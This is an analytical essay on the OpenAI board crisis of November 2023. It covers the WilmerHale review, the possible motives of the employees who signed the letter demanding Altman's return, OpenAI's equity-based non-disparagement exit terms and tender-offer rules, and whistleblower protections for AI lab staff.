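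Under the settlement, Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, which the signatories had not asked for. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to his dismissal, and that the board's 17 November announcement had accurately described its reasons. It also found that concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision.

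WilmerHale also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without warning important partners, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. The directors had not expected to destabilise the company. The firm found that they had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, who by then chaired the board, told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

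The summary should be read with some caution because OpenAI did not publish the report behind it, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. The board that commissioned the review was created by the settlement, and the signatories had suggested its chair by name. Still, the summary contains findings that are awkward for each side. They include a finding that the old board's statement was accurate, which would be unlikely in a whitewash of Altman.

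The finding that safety did not cause the dismissal also does not mean that the board's concerns about Altman were unrelated to safety. In 2026, former directors testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the board's concerns included Altman's "resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". McCauley said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Altman denied being dishonest.

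A board that relies on its chief executive for information cannot supervise safety if he misleads it. So even if the directors dismissed Altman over trust and had no particular dangerous model in mind, they could have been protecting their ability to oversee safety. Musk's lawyers made the more specific claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by the lawyers, testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was asked to assume that the claim was true, so his testimony does not help to establish it.

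### Opposing that board and opposing scrutiny

The letter weakened board oversight, one kind of independent scrutiny. OpenAI's independent directors, who had no shares at stake, had just dismissed the chief executive, and two of the three lost their seats before the end of the month. Later directors have the same legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but they know that using it could lead to mass resignations. The first new board also had an observer from Microsoft, which had wanted governance changes to prevent a repeat.

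The new board may also have known less about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in the Musk trial that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left, The Mendocino Voice reported. OpenAI's announcement of the three directors who joined in March 2024 mentions their experience in technology, nonprofits and company boards, but none in AI safety.

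The complaint about destroying the company supports the same conclusion. Employees would understandably resent the directors' remark, but OpenAI's staff had accepted in writing that the mission came before their own financial stake, and a nonprofit with that rule might, in an extreme case, have to let its company fail. By treating the remark as proof that the directors were unfit, the signatories rejected the principle as well as the way the board had applied it. However, the directors' exact words and their context are unknown, and the signatories may have thought that no such extreme case existed.

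The directors, however, had explained very little. They had accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty in a single sentence and appointed two interim replacements in three days. WilmerHale's criticisms of their process later supported much of the staff's complaint. Employees who want close oversight of their company can still distrust directors who act this way and don't explain why.

The signatories also didn't ask for an end to oversight. They called for two "lead independent directors", which qualifies Leopold Aschenbrenner's objection that the letter did not require an independent board. But they didn't specify what those directors should be independent of, or mention the rest of the board. The nonprofit kept control after the settlement, and the new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, strengthened its conflict of interest policy and created more committees.

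The disagreement is largely about what staff would have done if the board had explained itself properly. The directors could have shared Sutskever's memo, perhaps with names removed, but nobody knows how many people would have signed the letter after reading it. The one clue is how staff responded when Shear took over and promised to hire an independent investigator to look into Altman's dismissal, which, as PYMNTS reported, he said had "seriously damaged our trust". Employees who mainly wanted evidence could have demanded that inquiry first, and Altman's return only if the accusations proved empty. Instead, they demanded his return first. They may have feared that OpenAI would collapse before any inquiry finished, which was reasonable with Altman already hired by Microsoft. But it means that they were prepared to decide who should run OpenAI without knowing whether the accusations were true.

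The letter is therefore fair evidence that staff will resist a board that dismisses a leader they support without saying why, but poor evidence about their views on outside testing, which nobody had proposed. An employee could have signed and also wanted a government institute to test every new model. A fall in valuation from $86 billion to $29 billion would have cut the value of everyone's units by 66 percent, compared with 5 percent for the outside test in the earlier worked example. Staff who would fight the larger loss might accept the smaller one.

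The letter is also weak evidence of what staff can achieve against their own managers. Murati and many other executives signed it, the investors wanted the same outcome, and Microsoft had offered every signatory a job. Engineers who asked OpenAI to delay a profitable model until outsiders had tested it could not expect that support.

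## Why did more than 700 employees sign the letter?

At least five motives could have led OpenAI's staff to sign: money, loyalty to Sam Altman, fear of reprisal, fear that the company would collapse into Microsoft, and anger at directors who gave no reasons. There is evidence for all five, but it comes from very few people. Business Insider quoted some employees anonymously in December 2023, a few former insiders spoke in 2024, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made private messages and sworn testimony public in 2026. The messages are the most useful evidence because the letter's organisers wrote them while collecting signatures.

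### How the organisers gathered names

Altman proposed the petition himself. Late on Sunday 19 November 2023, around the time Microsoft announced that it was hiring him, he texted Mira Murati that "you all just need to get a petition of everyone saying they will quit". He described the plan as the best chance of getting the company back, and the new Microsoft unit as the fallback. The exchange is among the trial exhibits in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*. Altman had asked a few hours earlier whether "team" should send the board a letter, so the idea may have been circulating before he texted Murati.

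At 1:16 on Monday morning, Murati texted Microsoft's Satya Nadella to check a sentence in the draft letter promising that Microsoft had positions for all OpenAI staff "with the same compensation". She added that the organisers were removing the mention of pay from the public document and telling people about it privately. The published letter promised the jobs but didn't mention pay. Nadella confirmed the promise at 7:10.

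In another conversation that began just after four in the morning, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the petition had nearly 500 signatures. One was from Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted three days earlier to dismiss Altman. Murati planned to release the petition soon if the board did not resign at once.

Nearly two thirds of the company had therefore signed overnight, before the press had the letter. Managers and colleagues must have been contacting people at home to get so many signatures so quickly. Most of these early signatories would have had little time to think and would have heard about the crisis mainly from people who wanted them to sign.

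### Money and the Microsoft promise

In the bluntest statement about money, one employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). The remark is credible partly because it is unflattering, but it comes from one person, who may have been describing colleagues as much as themselves.

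Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* draws on the same article and reports that base salaries typically started at $300,000 and that a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years. The journalist Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, also said money played a large role. In an interview summarised in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, she said that employees stood to make millions of dollars each from the pending tender offer and expected their equity to be worthless if Altman left, because he managed the relationships with investors. The summary is AI-written and overstates the number of signatories, so her exact wording is uncertain, but the account agrees with press reports from the time.

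Hagey's point about investors explains why staff might have threatened to resign to protect their equity, even though a mass resignation would have destroyed it. Suppose an engineer held units worth $2 million at the tender price and thought they would be worth nothing without Altman. She would lose nothing by supporting the threat, because unless he returned, her units would be worthless whether she stayed or left. If she thought instead that the units would keep half their value under a new chief executive, the threat would put $1 million at risk. On money alone, she should then have wanted the letter sent only if she thought it had a better than even chance of working.

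Microsoft's promise reduced that risk. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written before the outcome was clear, predicted that Microsoft would replace key employees' "now worthless" units with its own stock, in packages above $10 million for those who had been at OpenAI for several years. But Sohail reports that the offer to match pay was only verbal, and that one employee doubted Microsoft would compensate anyone for lost equity. Microsoft had also laid off more than 10,000 people that year, and hundreds of its own staff were reportedly furious about the offer.

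Few of the signatories seem to have wanted to join Microsoft. A former employee who was still in touch with staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". DailyAI reports that, according to insiders, staff were ready to leave but meant to join other start-ups. On this account, the threat to resign was real and only the plan to join Microsoft was a bluff. Altman's text is consistent with this, because he too treated Microsoft as the fallback.

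Murati's message about pay is stronger evidence than any of the later quotations. The organisers evidently expected people to ask about their pay before signing and made sure staff had an answer. They may have left the promise out of the public version to keep the letter from looking mercenary. But Murati was still waiting for Nadella to confirm it, and they might reasonably have kept an unconfirmed promise out of a document that the press would print.

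Money alone does not easily explain the signatures. Recent recruits had no vested units to sell, and a company growing as fast as OpenAI almost certainly had more of them than the few dozen employees who didn't sign. Many people who would have received no cash from the tender must therefore have signed. They had paper wealth to protect, but so did everyone else. Olson's collective action problem also applies, since employees with large stakes had reason to hope the letter succeeded but little reason to sign it when they would benefit either way.

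### Attachment to Altman, and fear of him

Some employees publicly supported Altman before the letter circulated. SemiAnalysis noted that they replied to him with hearts on Saturday. Staff also repeated "OpenAI is nothing without its people" across social media, though someone could post that to praise colleagues without thinking highly of Altman.

Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, treated the signatures as an endorsement of Altman. When Helen Toner criticised Altman in 2024, Taylor replied that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for his reinstatement. But the letter combined several demands, so employees who wanted better governance could sign only by also asking for Altman's return. The two most prominent signatories are also poor examples of loyalty to Altman. Sutskever had written the memo accusing him of lying. Murati had given the directors some of their most detailed evidence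 of his failings as a manager, according to a passage from Hagey's book quoted in *More details of when Sam Altman was fired by the OpenAI board* (2025).

Altman also campaigned for his return. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, wrote that on the day of his dismissal he set up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house. Altman says he was going to accept the decision until others fought back. His texts show that on Sunday evening he was willing to walk away if that helped, and that by midnight he was planning the petition. Many employees may have liked and admired him, but their signatures aren't proof of that, because his allies were asking them to sign.

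In the 2024 interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that reporters had overlooked how frightened people were of opposing Altman. She said some had seen him retaliate against critics or had suffered it themselves. When colleagues began to call for his return, these people could not object, she said, because he might come back and make their lives miserable.

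Toner named no one and gave no example of reprisal. She had lost her board seat because of the letter, so the explanation that staff signed under duress suits her. Taylor's reply did not address the claim. Sohail reports that some employees told Business Insider they felt pressure to sign, which separately supports part of Toner's account.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had refused to sign the letter and spoke of pressure to do so, in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that the company cited a security memo he had sent to the board as a reason, and had questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document with sensitive information, which he denies. The article does not connect his dismissal to the letter. The blogger thezvi suggests that a large share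 of those who didn't sign were gone within six months. That could reflect reprisal, but people who distrusted Altman had reason to leave once he returned, and 30 or so people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

An anonymous letter dated 21 November 2023, supposedly from former employees, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of creating an "environment of fear and intimidation". Cybernews' *Former OpenAI staffers slam CEO Sam Altman in new tell-all letter* could not confirm the letter was genuine, and the letter deserves almost no weight.

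Fear of Altman probably explains late signatures better than early ones. At two o'clock on Monday morning he did not work for OpenAI, the board had just appointed someone else, and anyone who signed was defying the people in charge. A frightened employee had as much reason to wait as to sign. By Monday afternoon, most of the company had signed and Microsoft was willing to see Altman return, so the risk was in not signing. Fear of an immediate manager could explain early signatures too, because a manager who asked for a signature that night would still be their manager whichever side won.

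### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

Toner began her explanation by saying that people inside the company had told staff there were only two options. Either Altman would return at once, with a new board of his choosing and no accountability, or the company would be destroyed. She said that these were never the only options, and the eventual settlement was neither. But she understood why people who believed what they were told would "fall in line".

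She then listed reasons employees dreaded the company's destruction. Some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, while others loved their team, didn't want to lose their job or cared about the work. This changes how the five motives relate to one another, because fear of collapse is a belief about what will happen and money is one reason to care about it. Two people could sign out of the same fear, one to protect $3 million and the other to protect a research project, and both could truthfully say they were trying to save the company.

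By Monday, OpenAI was in real danger of losing its staff. Five senior people had gone, and Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, described Nadella and Salesforce's Marc Benioff as leading the effort to recruit the rest. Murati asked Nadella that morning to show support publicly because she feared losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI's executives had also threatened to leave. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, describes a meeting at which they gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or else the executive team would quit.

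The letter responded to the threat of OpenAI's collapse and also made it more likely. OpenAI could have survived losing five people, but not 700. Each signature strengthened the belief that the company would fall apart unless the board gave way, which gave the next employee a reason to sign. Rumour may also have encouraged people to sign. Altman told Murati on Sunday evening that the team thought the directors wanted OpenAI's intellectual property to go to its rival Anthropic. She answered that the directors only wanted to keep his hand off artificial general intelligence.

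Two signatories have explained their choice under oath. One of them, Sutskever, testified that he changed his mind and signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He said he felt he had put his life into OpenAI, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

Sutskever also had a large sum at stake. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reported that he put his holding at roughly $7 billion, when WIRED gave OpenAI's value as $850 billion. The same fraction of an $86 billion company would be about $700 million, but this is only a rough guide to what he held in 2023, because OpenAI has since raised new money and changed the terms of its equity. Musk's lawyers asked to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake. The judge refused but let both sides question him more freely.

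Sutskever's stake was about as large on Friday, when he voted to dismiss Altman, as it was on Monday, when he signed the letter, so the money did not stop him from exercising oversight at first. Over the weekend, the company had come to seem less likely to survive. That is consistent with his testimony, but also with his having just realised that he might lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Sutskever himself may not know how much each consideration influenced him, particularly after two and a half years.

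Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, told the court that she signed because she expected Microsoft to care less about safety. Her stated reason was not financial. If nearly everyone was about to move to Microsoft, a person worried about dangerous AI might prefer OpenAI under Altman to a Microsoft laboratory with the same staff and no nonprofit above it. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, so she was not there to defend the company. She valued the expertise of the board whose removal the letter demanded, and she had doubts about the directors who replaced it.

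Campbell's testimony disproves the claim that everyone who signed cared more about wealth than safety, but it doesn't show how many others reasoned as she did. Safety staff were a minority at OpenAI, and those who later left over safety were more likely than most to testify in court about why they signed.

### Anger at a board that gave no reasons

Of the five motives, the signatories explained only anger at length. They wrote that the directors' actions had made it obvious that the board was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in TRT World's *Hundreds of OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*. People outside the company were also critical. Even Emmett Shear, the board's own appointee, said the removal had been handled "very badly", and Nadella testified in 2026 that he never got clarity about the lack of candour that had led to it. Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman better than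 almost anyone, criticised his fellow directors for rushing and for relying on poor legal advice.

The directors told staff a little more than they had told the public. In a memo on Sunday night, they wrote that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no example. According to Hagey, this was because they felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and they were counting on her to calm the staff, but she led the revolt instead.

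Murati therefore knew much that other signatories did not. On Sunday evening she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. A few hours later she was organising a letter that criticised them for never providing written evidence. The complaint may have been accurate, since a spoken explanation is not written evidence, and Murati may have found the reasons inadequate. Transformer noted that she had played down her earlier concerns about Altman after the press reported them. But most employees could not know that one of the main organisers had heard the board's case and helped to make it. Their anger at being told nothing was justified, but some of their fellow signatories were partly to blame.

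Anger at the unexplained dismissal is the motive that matters most for outside scrutiny, because it depends on how overseers behave and not on whether they exist. An employee who signed for this reason might accept a test by an outside body that published its method and results. But anger is easy to claim, and someone who signed for money, or because a manager called, would also prefer to cite the board's silence.

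### How signatures multiply

The number of people who sign a letter can be much larger than the number who would have signed it alone. Sociologists explain this with thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will join in. Suppose that OpenAI's 770 employees had these thresholds:

- 50 people sign whatever anyone else does.
- 150 sign once there are 50 names.
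- 300 sign once there are 200 names.
- 240 sign once there are 500 names.
- 30 never sign.

In one possible scenario, only 50 people, about 6 percent of the staff, feel strongly enough to sign on their own. They persuade another 150 to sign, those 200 persuade another 300, and those 500 persuade the last 240, so the letter ends with 740 signatures. If one of the first 50 had been asleep, the letter would have stopped at 49. The total would also have been 740 if all 740 people had been furious from the start.

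The real count rose in a way that fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. After Murati reported nearly 500 names, about 270 employees had yet to sign, and roughly nine in ten of them did so by the end of Monday. Employees could follow the total on Twitter, where Lilian Weng of OpenAI posted a figure of about 650 and her colleague Will Depue later posted 730 (The Decoder, 2023). Numbers like these no doubt persuaded some of the late signatories, while others had been asleep when the petition went round.

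An employee who knows nothing about the dispute may assume that 500 colleagues have good grounds for signing. But if most of the 500 made the same assumption, the list is much weaker evidence than it seems. Sutskever's name was especially persuasive because he was a director who had voted for the dismissal and now opposed it. He has not withdrawn his accusations against Altman, though a reader might have concluded from his signature that they were unfounded. In 2026 he said he had supported the dismissal because executives need correct information.

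Equity also gives employees more reason to sign as others do. If 50 people leave a company, the units of those who remain lose some of their value, but if 700 leave, the units lose nearly all of it. An employee who would have been content to stay under a new chief executive therefore gains little from refusing to sign once nearly everyone else has promised to go. People who have not signed also become easier to identify as the list grows. In a company of 770, a person who refuses is one of 670 when the letter has 100 names and one of 30 when it has 740.

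Altman and the senior managers started this cascade. They had large stakes, close ties to one another and the best information. Equity could therefore have shaped the letter through them, even if most ordinary signatories had no strong financial motive.

### Why the evidence cannot separate the motives

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of employees preferred a conventional start-up, in part because their equity would be worth millions. That may be right, but the article infers this preference from their signatures, and employees could have signed for at least four other reasons.

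To find out whether equity made people sign, one would compare employees who owned a lot with employees who owned little. The final list is almost useless for this because nearly everyone held units and nearly everyone signed. By the highest count, 747 of 770 employees signed, leaving 23 who did not. Suppose the staff were divided by size of stake into two halves of 385, with 8 of the 23 in the half with larger stakes and 15 in the other. The signing rates would be 98 and 96 percent. If equity had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in five. There is also no company like OpenAI whose staff lost their chief executive in the same way but had no equity.

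The personal accounts can't settle why employees signed. Toner was the letter's target, Sutskever is a multibillion-dollar shareholder, and the employees who spoke to Business Insider are anonymous. Campbell and Aschenbrenner both left OpenAI unhappy with its direction. Their accounts may still be true, and several were awkward for the people who gave them. But people who agree to speak are not a random sample of 700 colleagues, and together they describe every motive on the list.

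When each person signed would be far better evidence of motive than whether they signed, because nearly everyone eventually did, but at different times. The five motives predict different early signatories and different staff reactions to a proposed outside test of a new model.

| Motive | Who should have signed earliest | Likely reaction to an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Staff with the most vested units to sell | Opposition if the delay costs more than the safety gain is worth to shareholders |
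| Loyalty to Altman | People he had recruited or worked with closely | Agreement with whatever position he takes |
| Fear of reprisal | Few people at first, then a surge once his return looked likely | Public silence if managers object, and more support in an anonymous survey |
| Fear of collapse | Staff who thought Microsoft would absorb their work | Acceptance, unless the test could ruin the company |
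| Anger at the board | Staff who knew least about its reasons | Acceptance if the testers explain their findings |

The organisers presumably know when each person signed, and OpenAI knows how much equity each employee held, how much had vested and who could sell in the tender offer. The most useful comparison would be between employees who had just become eligible to sell and those who had just missed the cutoff. The two groups would have been similar in experience and in how well they knew Altman, but only one was about to receive cash. If the eligible employees signed hours earlier, that would be good evidence that the tender offer mattered. If both groups signed at the same time, the offer probably mattered less, although paper wealth could still have influenced both.

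Managers' messages to their teams that night would help show whether employees signed out of fear or agreement, since "I need your name by six" puts much more pressure on an employee than "please read this." The trial exhibits cover messages between executives, and similar records from lower in the company may still exist. OpenAI could also have someone match the signing times to the share records and publish only the totals, without identifying any employee.

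## Can a company use its control of employee shares to discourage criticism?

Few OpenAI employees have publicly explained why they signed the November 2023 letter. Fear of losing their shares may partly explain their silence, at least among those who have left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused.

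### How control of sales can punish a critic

A private lab decides who may take part in its tender offers, so it can punish critics without firing or suing them. An excluded critic still owns the shares but can't turn them into cash.

Suppose a former employee holds $8 million of vested equity and thinks that publishing a critical article carries a 1 percent chance that the company will exclude her from every future sale. If she regards shares she can never sell as worthless, the article costs her $80,000 on average. In the earlier example, signing a letter changed the expected value of the signer's shares by about $32. The threat of exclusion deters people far more because the whole loss falls on the critic. It is a selective incentive of the kind Olson described, and it costs the company little as long as everybody stays quiet.

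The threat is weaker when a company is close to going public, because critics can then hope to sell their shares on the stock market. In spring 2024 OpenAI was not close to going public, and CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described private sales as shareholders' only way to get cash in the near term.

### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) that she had seen an exit agreement barring former OpenAI staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. The secrecy also meant that a regulator who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether they had none or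 had signed away the right to make them.

Five days later Vox published some of the documents. Under a termination letter, departing employees with vested units had to sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue, within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". OpenAI's release came with the ban on criticism. Employers usually offer extra severance pay in return for such promises, but OpenAI offered only what the person had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

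OpenAI also gave people little time to review the paperwork, and most signed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to study it, a company representative repeated the seven-day limit. When a second person wanted two more weeks, another representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him documents that let him keep his units but said that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that OpenAI arranged. Being shut out of those sales would have cost him nearly as much as losing the units, while letting OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

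OpenAI's legal basis for these threats was the founding documents of the holding company that managed staff equity. Under these documents, leavers would lose their vested equity unless they signed a release within 60 days, and the company had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Another clause allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. That clause could have affected current employees as well as leavers, because OpenAI chose whom to dismiss. Altman signed the documents on 10 April 2023.

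### What OpenAI said and changed

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. On 18 May Altman posted an apology. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that the exit documents should never have mentioned cancelling it, and that he had not known they did. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

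Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the clauses, because chief executives may not read all of the long legal documents that other people write for them to sign. Kwon's account is harder to accept because he signed a letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses got into the founding documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

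According to CNBC, OpenAI promised former employees in a 23 May memo that it would not cancel any vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the promise also covered people who spoke out about the company. OpenAI also said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork.

The company made one exception, for mutual non-disparagement promises, in which OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the person. Senior people who negotiated their own departures seem the most likely to have such terms, and they may know the most about how the company makes decisions. It was also hard to check who had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published after the memo, pointed out how few former staff had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to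 statements that some internet companies put on their websites, saying they had never received a government demand for customer data. If a company received a demand that the law forbade it to reveal, it removed the statement. Similarly, when some former employees announce that they are free to speak, the silence of the others becomes more informative.

OpenAI's claim that it never took back vested equity may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the threat was harmless. If nearly everyone signs, the company almost never has a reason to carry out the threat. How it treated the people who refused to sign is better evidence.

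### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence, and he refused to sign the exit paperwork. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to NZ Herald, and was prepared to lose all of it. TIME put the equity at about $2 million.

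Kokotajlo gave his reasons on the forum LessWrong, in replies to simeon_c, a user who had proposed that funders compensate him. He wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He estimated that the equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. If that estimate and the $1.7 million are both right, his family had $2 million in total and he was ready to live on the remaining $300,000. He still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined, so his refusal preserved his right to give opinions about the company but not to reveal its secrets.

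Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. One commenter asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done by giving the money away. Another thought it very probably was, because he might go on to lead work on AI safety or policy, and people who have secretly promised not to criticise a major lab should not hold such posts. Someone else suggested that funders should pay for a lawsuit instead of compensating individuals, because a ruling against OpenAI would protect every former employee, including those who never heard about the compensation.

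Kokotajlo probably kept his equity. Piper reported on 17 May that he had to surrender it, but the memo six days later covered people who had not signed. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, interviewed him after his 2025 forecast *AI 2027* and described him as having risked the money, not lost it. He could not have known the outcome when he refused to sign in April. The same decision would now put much more money at risk, since OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion to $850 billion in the following two years.

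The threat did not silence him, but he was willing to lose most of his family's wealth. If only people willing to accept such a loss speak up, many warnings will be missed.

### Who may sell in a tender offer

The May memo did not settle whether former staff could sell their shares. In June 2024, CNBC obtained OpenAI's account of its three tender offers since 2021, which showed that former employees had typically sold months after current staff. In at least two offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees. People who had joined competitors were excluded from the official offers and sold through separate deals with OpenAI or investors it had approved.

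OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. But under the old limits, a current employee with $8 million of vested units could have sold everything in one round, while a former employee with the same holding could have sold only a quarter of it before having to wait for the next sale. OpenAI hoped to hold sales about once a year but did not promise to.

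The company gave reasons unrelated to criticism. Separating the groups stopped negotiations with former employees from delaying sales by current staff. The law also required OpenAI to share the same information with everyone in a tender offer, and past offers had disclosed detailed finances and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. That is a good reason to exclude a competitor's staff from an offer, but it doesn't explain the $2 million limit on a former employee who had gone to teach at a university. The exit paperwork also required anyone who wanted to sell to comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI", which allowed the company to exclude people for other reasons.

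One former employee asked OpenAI in late May whether it would exclude anyone from a tender offer, and in what circumstances. He had received no reply by the time CNBC published its report. Former staff also worried about a clause that let OpenAI buy out a leaver at "fair market value" whenever it chose. They had filed tax documents that valued their units at $0 on the date of the grant. That figure would not obviously fix the price years later, and OpenAI said it had never forced a repurchase at $0. But the company could still have bought out a critic just before its valuation rose sharply.

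OpenAI reversed most of these rules within two weeks. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, that people at competitors could join the official offers, and that OpenAI would not enforce the buyout clause. Current employees kept priority only when holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. If investors wanted $1 billion of units, and current staff offered $900 million and former staff $300 million, current staff would sell everything and former staff would sell only a third of what they offered. With equal percentage cuts, both groups would sell about 83 percent of what they offered.

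As far as outsiders can tell, later sales followed the new policy. Fortune reported that OpenAI had loosened its rules for the sale in late 2024, so Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other former OpenAI staff running the rival company might have been able to sell any OpenAI shares they held. Keegan reported in *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each* that more than 600 current and former employees took part in the October 2025 sale. Neither report shows whether OpenAI excluded anyone.

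OpenAI kept control over gifts of shares for longer. It had previously let current employees donate vested equity to charity, which reduces their tax, but the June 2024 reversal did not mention donations. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reported that donations restarted in November 2025, for former staff as well, about 18 months after OpenAI had first told workers to expect them. The halt affected loyal employees and critics alike, so it isn't evidence of retaliation, but it shows how much OpenAI's timing matters to employees who plan to give their wealth away.

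### What protects critics now

The clearest protection against a repeat is OpenAI's public promise not to do it. But the promise is a company policy, and the changes CNBC listed did not include the commitment Vox had asked for, that criticism would never affect a person's right to sell.

American law gave employees little protection against this kind of pressure in 2024. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Kokotajlo and other critics without charge, told the New York Times that whistleblower protections typically covered reports of illegal activity. Releasing a dangerous model may be legal, so a warning about one might not be protected. Lawyers told CNBC that OpenAI's treatment of staff who joined competitors might be challenged as a penalty for changing jobs. The Federal Trade Commission had just voted to ban such penalties, but a federal court in Texas struck down the ban in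 August 2024, before it took effect.

In a July 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for tips. SEC rules forbid contracts that hinder people from reporting possible breaches of securities law. The rules help an engineer who believes that managers misled investors about a model's safety, but they help much less if managers told investors the truth and released the model anyway.

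California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to filling the gap that Lessig described. It bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks, and from retaliating against those who do. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has broken the act. Dangerous activities can be reported even if they break no other law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

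However, the act protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not social media posts or interviews with journalists. The act also refers to employees, so it's uncertain how far it helps former employees who still need the company's permission to sell their shares, as the people OpenAI threatened did. If a lab kept a protected employee out of a tender offer after a report, a court would have to decide whether this was retaliation, but the employee would have a strong argument.

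A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. As Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, it would protect people nationwide who report serious dangers from AI, even if no specific law forbids the conduct. Employers could not use employment agreements to make staff waive these rights.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, but wrote that the company had never tied the terms to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Google DeepMind's parent is a listed company, so it has much less power over when former staff sell their shares.

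### What no rule removes

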